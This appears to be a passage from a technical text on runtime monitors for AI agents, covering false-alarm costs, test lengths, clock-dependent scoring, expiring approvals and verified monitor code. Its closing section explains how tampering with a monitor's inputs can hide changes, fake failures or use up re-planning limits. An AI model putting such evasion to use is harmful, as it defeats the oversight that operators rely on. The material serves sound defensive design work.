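The perfect alarm has to deliver the same message as the real one. If it also describes the change, as LiveGeo's supplied updates did, the comparison also measures the benefit of information the detector can't provide. A fourth version, which sends the message at random times, as often as the real monitor does, measures the effect of the interruption itself.

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe 1,000 tasks of 200 calls each, with a relevant change in 200 of the tasks and at most one alarm per task.

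| | No monitor | Real monitor | Perfect alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes detected, out of 200 | – | 190 | 200 |
| Average delay in calls | – | 15 | 0 |
| False alarms in the 800 unchanged tasks | – | 160 | 0 |
| Rounds of re-planning | 0 | 350 | 200 |
| Unchanged tasks completed, out of 800 | 720 | 648 | 720 |
| Changed tasks completed, out of 200 | 80 | 116 | 128 |
| All tasks completed, out of 1,000 | 800 | 764 | 848 |

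This monitor detects 95% of changes and raises only one false alarm per 1,000 change-free calls, but it reduces the number of completed tasks by 36. Re-planning after real changes saves 40 tasks and causes 4 to fail, while re-planning after false alarms causes another 72 to fail. A higher threshold would help because a CUSUM can make false alarms ten times rarer by waiting about seven calls longer to raise an alarm, which would reduce the 72 failures to about seven.

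Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the net effect on the success rate as

p · r − (1 − p) · d,

where p is the share of tasks that fail without the monitor, r is the share of those failures it rescues, and d is the share of would-be successes it ruins. In the invented example, this is 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.095 = −0.036. A monitor helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d), which is 32% here.

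In one set of experiments, a small language model was trained to predict whether an agent would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. On question-answering tasks, this cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7 stayed at 70%. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time when left alone, 51% with the predictor and 49% with equally frequent random interruptions. Most of the harm therefore came from interrupting the agent. Even perfect prediction would have added only 4 to 8 percentage points to the success rate.

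Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. Their pilot on household tasks, where the agent failed 89% of the time, correctly predicted a small gain. But when the agent succeeds at just one task in ten, a pilot of 50 tasks gives only a rough estimate of d.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes another case where better detection did not lead to more wins, a Monopoly contest run by an independent evaluator. The evaluator changed the game partway through each series of 100 games. In one of the hard conditions, an agent scored 48% on detection, twice the best competitor's score, but won 29% of its games, compared with 43% for the best competitor. The same agent had won 76% of its games when nothing changed.

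### How many change-free steps a claim needs

Suppose a monitor raises no false alarm in n change-free calls. If the true false-alarm rate were p per call, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn), which is 5% when pn = ln 20 ≈ 3. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If false alarms occur, the tester must run a longer test to make the same claim.

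| Claim: fewer than one false alarm in | Calls needed with no false alarm | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 calls | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 10,000 calls | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 100,000 calls | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

The tester has to fix the test's length beforehand, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the confidence level wrong. The shortest test is also hard to pass. A CUSUM with an average run length of 8,900 calls is almost nine times better than the first claim requires, but it still has a 29% chance of at least one false alarm in 3,000 calls.

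The rule assumes that calls are independent, but calls from a single afternoon may all share the same network conditions, so the test runs should be spread over different days. They should also be at least as long as those in actual use. A CUSUM restarts from zero in each run and rarely has time to reach its threshold in a short one, so testing on many short runs would understate the false-alarm rate.

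A statistical detector can process 300,000 recorded calls quickly, but someone has to establish that the recording contains no change. A simulation guarantees that there is no change, but it may leave out the clustered failures that cause false alarms in practice. The rule of three also applies to misses. If the monitor catches all 60 test changes of one kind, the tester can claim that it misses fewer than 5% of such changes.

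### Monitors on the wrong clock

Some monitors keep a score that rises with each sign of trouble and fades with time. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, June 2026) shows that whether such a monitor works can depend on how often the agent acts. One monitor in the study adds 0.15 to its score after each error, halves the score every 150 seconds, and raises an alarm at 0.7. If the agent acts once a second, five errors in a row trigger the alarm, and a score at its maximum of 1 takes 77 error-free seconds to fall below 0.7. If the agent acts once a minute, the score levels off at 0.62 even when every action fails, so the alarm never goes off.

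Modgil tested a more elaborate monitor, which computes a score estimating an agent's "frustration", by replaying 20 recorded coding runs with different gaps between actions. With gaps of up to 1 second, the score crossed the threshold in all 20 runs and stayed above it. With 60-second gaps, it reached the threshold in only one run, and with gaps of 150 seconds or more, it never did. An earlier study by Modgil missed this effect because a software fault set every gap to zero, so the score never faded.

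A CUSUM that updates once per action raised identical alarms at every speed because its updates don't depend on elapsed time. But it raised alarms almost constantly, because it tolerated an error rate of 10% and the runs had error rates of 9% to 64%. A trigger that fired only when the frustration score rose past the threshold went off at most three times per run.

In five live runs with the small model GPT-5.4-mini, the median gap was 1.5 seconds, within the constant-alarm range. The first version of the paper applied this result to coding agents in general, but a correction limits it to the set-up Modgil measured. In a companion study, a commercial system with larger models acted more slowly, and its shorter sessions gave the monitor too little evidence to reach its maximum score.

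A tester can find this fault by replaying the same trace at several speeds, including one with long pauses for human approval. But a limit counted in steps can't detect that a login has expired after 30 minutes. Ferrando notes that checking freshness in physical time requires timestamps.

### Verdicts that go stale before use

A monitor's verdict can be correct when it is made but out of date by the time the agent receives it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a booking. The user changes the date to 21 June during those seconds, but the agent still books 14 June.

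In *Approved Too Late* (August 2026), Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik measured how often the verdict on a proposed action changes over time. They used five simulated systems that adjust themselves while running, such as a sensor network and a job dispatcher. They checked the same action against the system's state when the agent proposed it and again several steps later. After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in the job dispatcher and 48.4% in the sensor network. Eight steps take two seconds in a system that acts every quarter of a second, but the length of a step differs between the simulators.

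These figures include rejections that became approvals. Expired approvals are the dangerous case, and between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals had expired after eight steps. Checking faster would not always help, because in two of the systems nearly half of all verdicts had already changed after one step.

Shraga and colleagues propose giving each approval an expiry time, equal to the distance from the safety limit divided by the recent average change per step. If the limit on lost data packets is 10%, the current loss is 6%, and it has been changing by one percentage point per step, the approval lasts four steps. After that, the system uses a fallback. The method reduced expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%, but an abrupt change can still reach the limit before the approval expires.

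Refusing more actions also reduces expired approvals. A simpler rule that considered only the distance from the limit let none expire, but it lowered the sensor network's average reward from −960 to −1,050, while the full method kept it at −960. The researchers compared the two in only one system, using approvals from a perfect checker instead of a language model.

Testers should delay a regime-change monitor's verdicts by as long as they will be delayed in use. The system should check again before the agent takes an action it can't undo.

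### What verified monitor code establishes

A monitor's own code can contain errors. Copilot, a monitoring language used at NASA, translates a specification into a C program. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built that proves, for each translated monitor, that the C program gives the same outputs as the specification. While developing it, they found several errors in the translator. One function should have returned 0 for an input of 0, but the C version returned 1. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors that the tool checked.

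Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues (2020), in *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications*, did similar work for Lola, the stream language described earlier. Their tool found a possible division by zero in a published specification for drone flights. After they removed the division, only four proof attempts succeeded. Two ran for more than three hours without finishing, and four crashed or were inconclusive.

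Such proofs hold only if other software behaves as assumed. Scott and colleagues assume that the C compiler is correct and that the code an alarm calls doesn't corrupt the monitor's memory. Their proof covers the program compiled without optimisation, but engineers may install an optimised version. Khan proves that a set of detectors flags exactly the formally defined conflicts between agents, but assumes that a language model always gives the same output for the same input. In practice outputs vary, so a flagged conflict may have made no difference to what the agent did.

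Scott and colleagues distinguish verifying a monitor, or proving that its code matches the specification, from validating it, or showing that the specification expresses what people intended. Verified code for the rule "four failures in the last ten calls" would still raise a false alarm about every 249 calls. A proof also can't show that 75% is the right requirement or that the log includes every retry. The tester has to check the log separately, for example by deleting, duplicating and delaying events to see whether anyone notices.

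### Tampered observations

Someone who can alter what the monitor reads can hide a real change or fake failures that trigger needless re-planning. Tests with accidental faults don't measure this risk, and Shraga and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate tampering.

A log that reveals later alterations offers partial protection. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that reads from such a log, and the paper calls the resulting record complete and trustworthy. But the log protects an entry only after the system writes it, so if a tool falsely reports success, the log will preserve the false report.

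A monitor can detect false reports by checking them against independent sources. For example, it could compare the record service's success messages with the records that arrive, or request a test record whose contents it already knows. If two sources conflict, the monitor can tell that there is a problem but not which source is wrong. A third source can show which one is wrong, unless the same attacker controls two of the three, which is easier if they run on the same server.

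A limit on re-planning caps the damage from false alarms. If each needless new plan leads to ten failed calls, a limit of three plans per hour means at most 30 failed calls an hour. However, an attacker could use up the limit with false alarms just before a real change. An agent that reaches the limit should switch to a fallback that doesn't rely on the suspect data, although an attacker can still force the agent into this weaker fallback.

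Designers can also calculate how much harm could escape detection. With the CUSUM from the running example and a threshold of 6.9, at most 230 failures in 1,000 calls can occur without an alarm, however they are spaced. A healthy service would have about 100, so the undetected excess is at most about 130. This limit applies only to failures that are reported to the monitor. If an attacker can report failures as successes, there is no limit on undetected failures. Only a source that the attacker doesn't control can then reveal the change.
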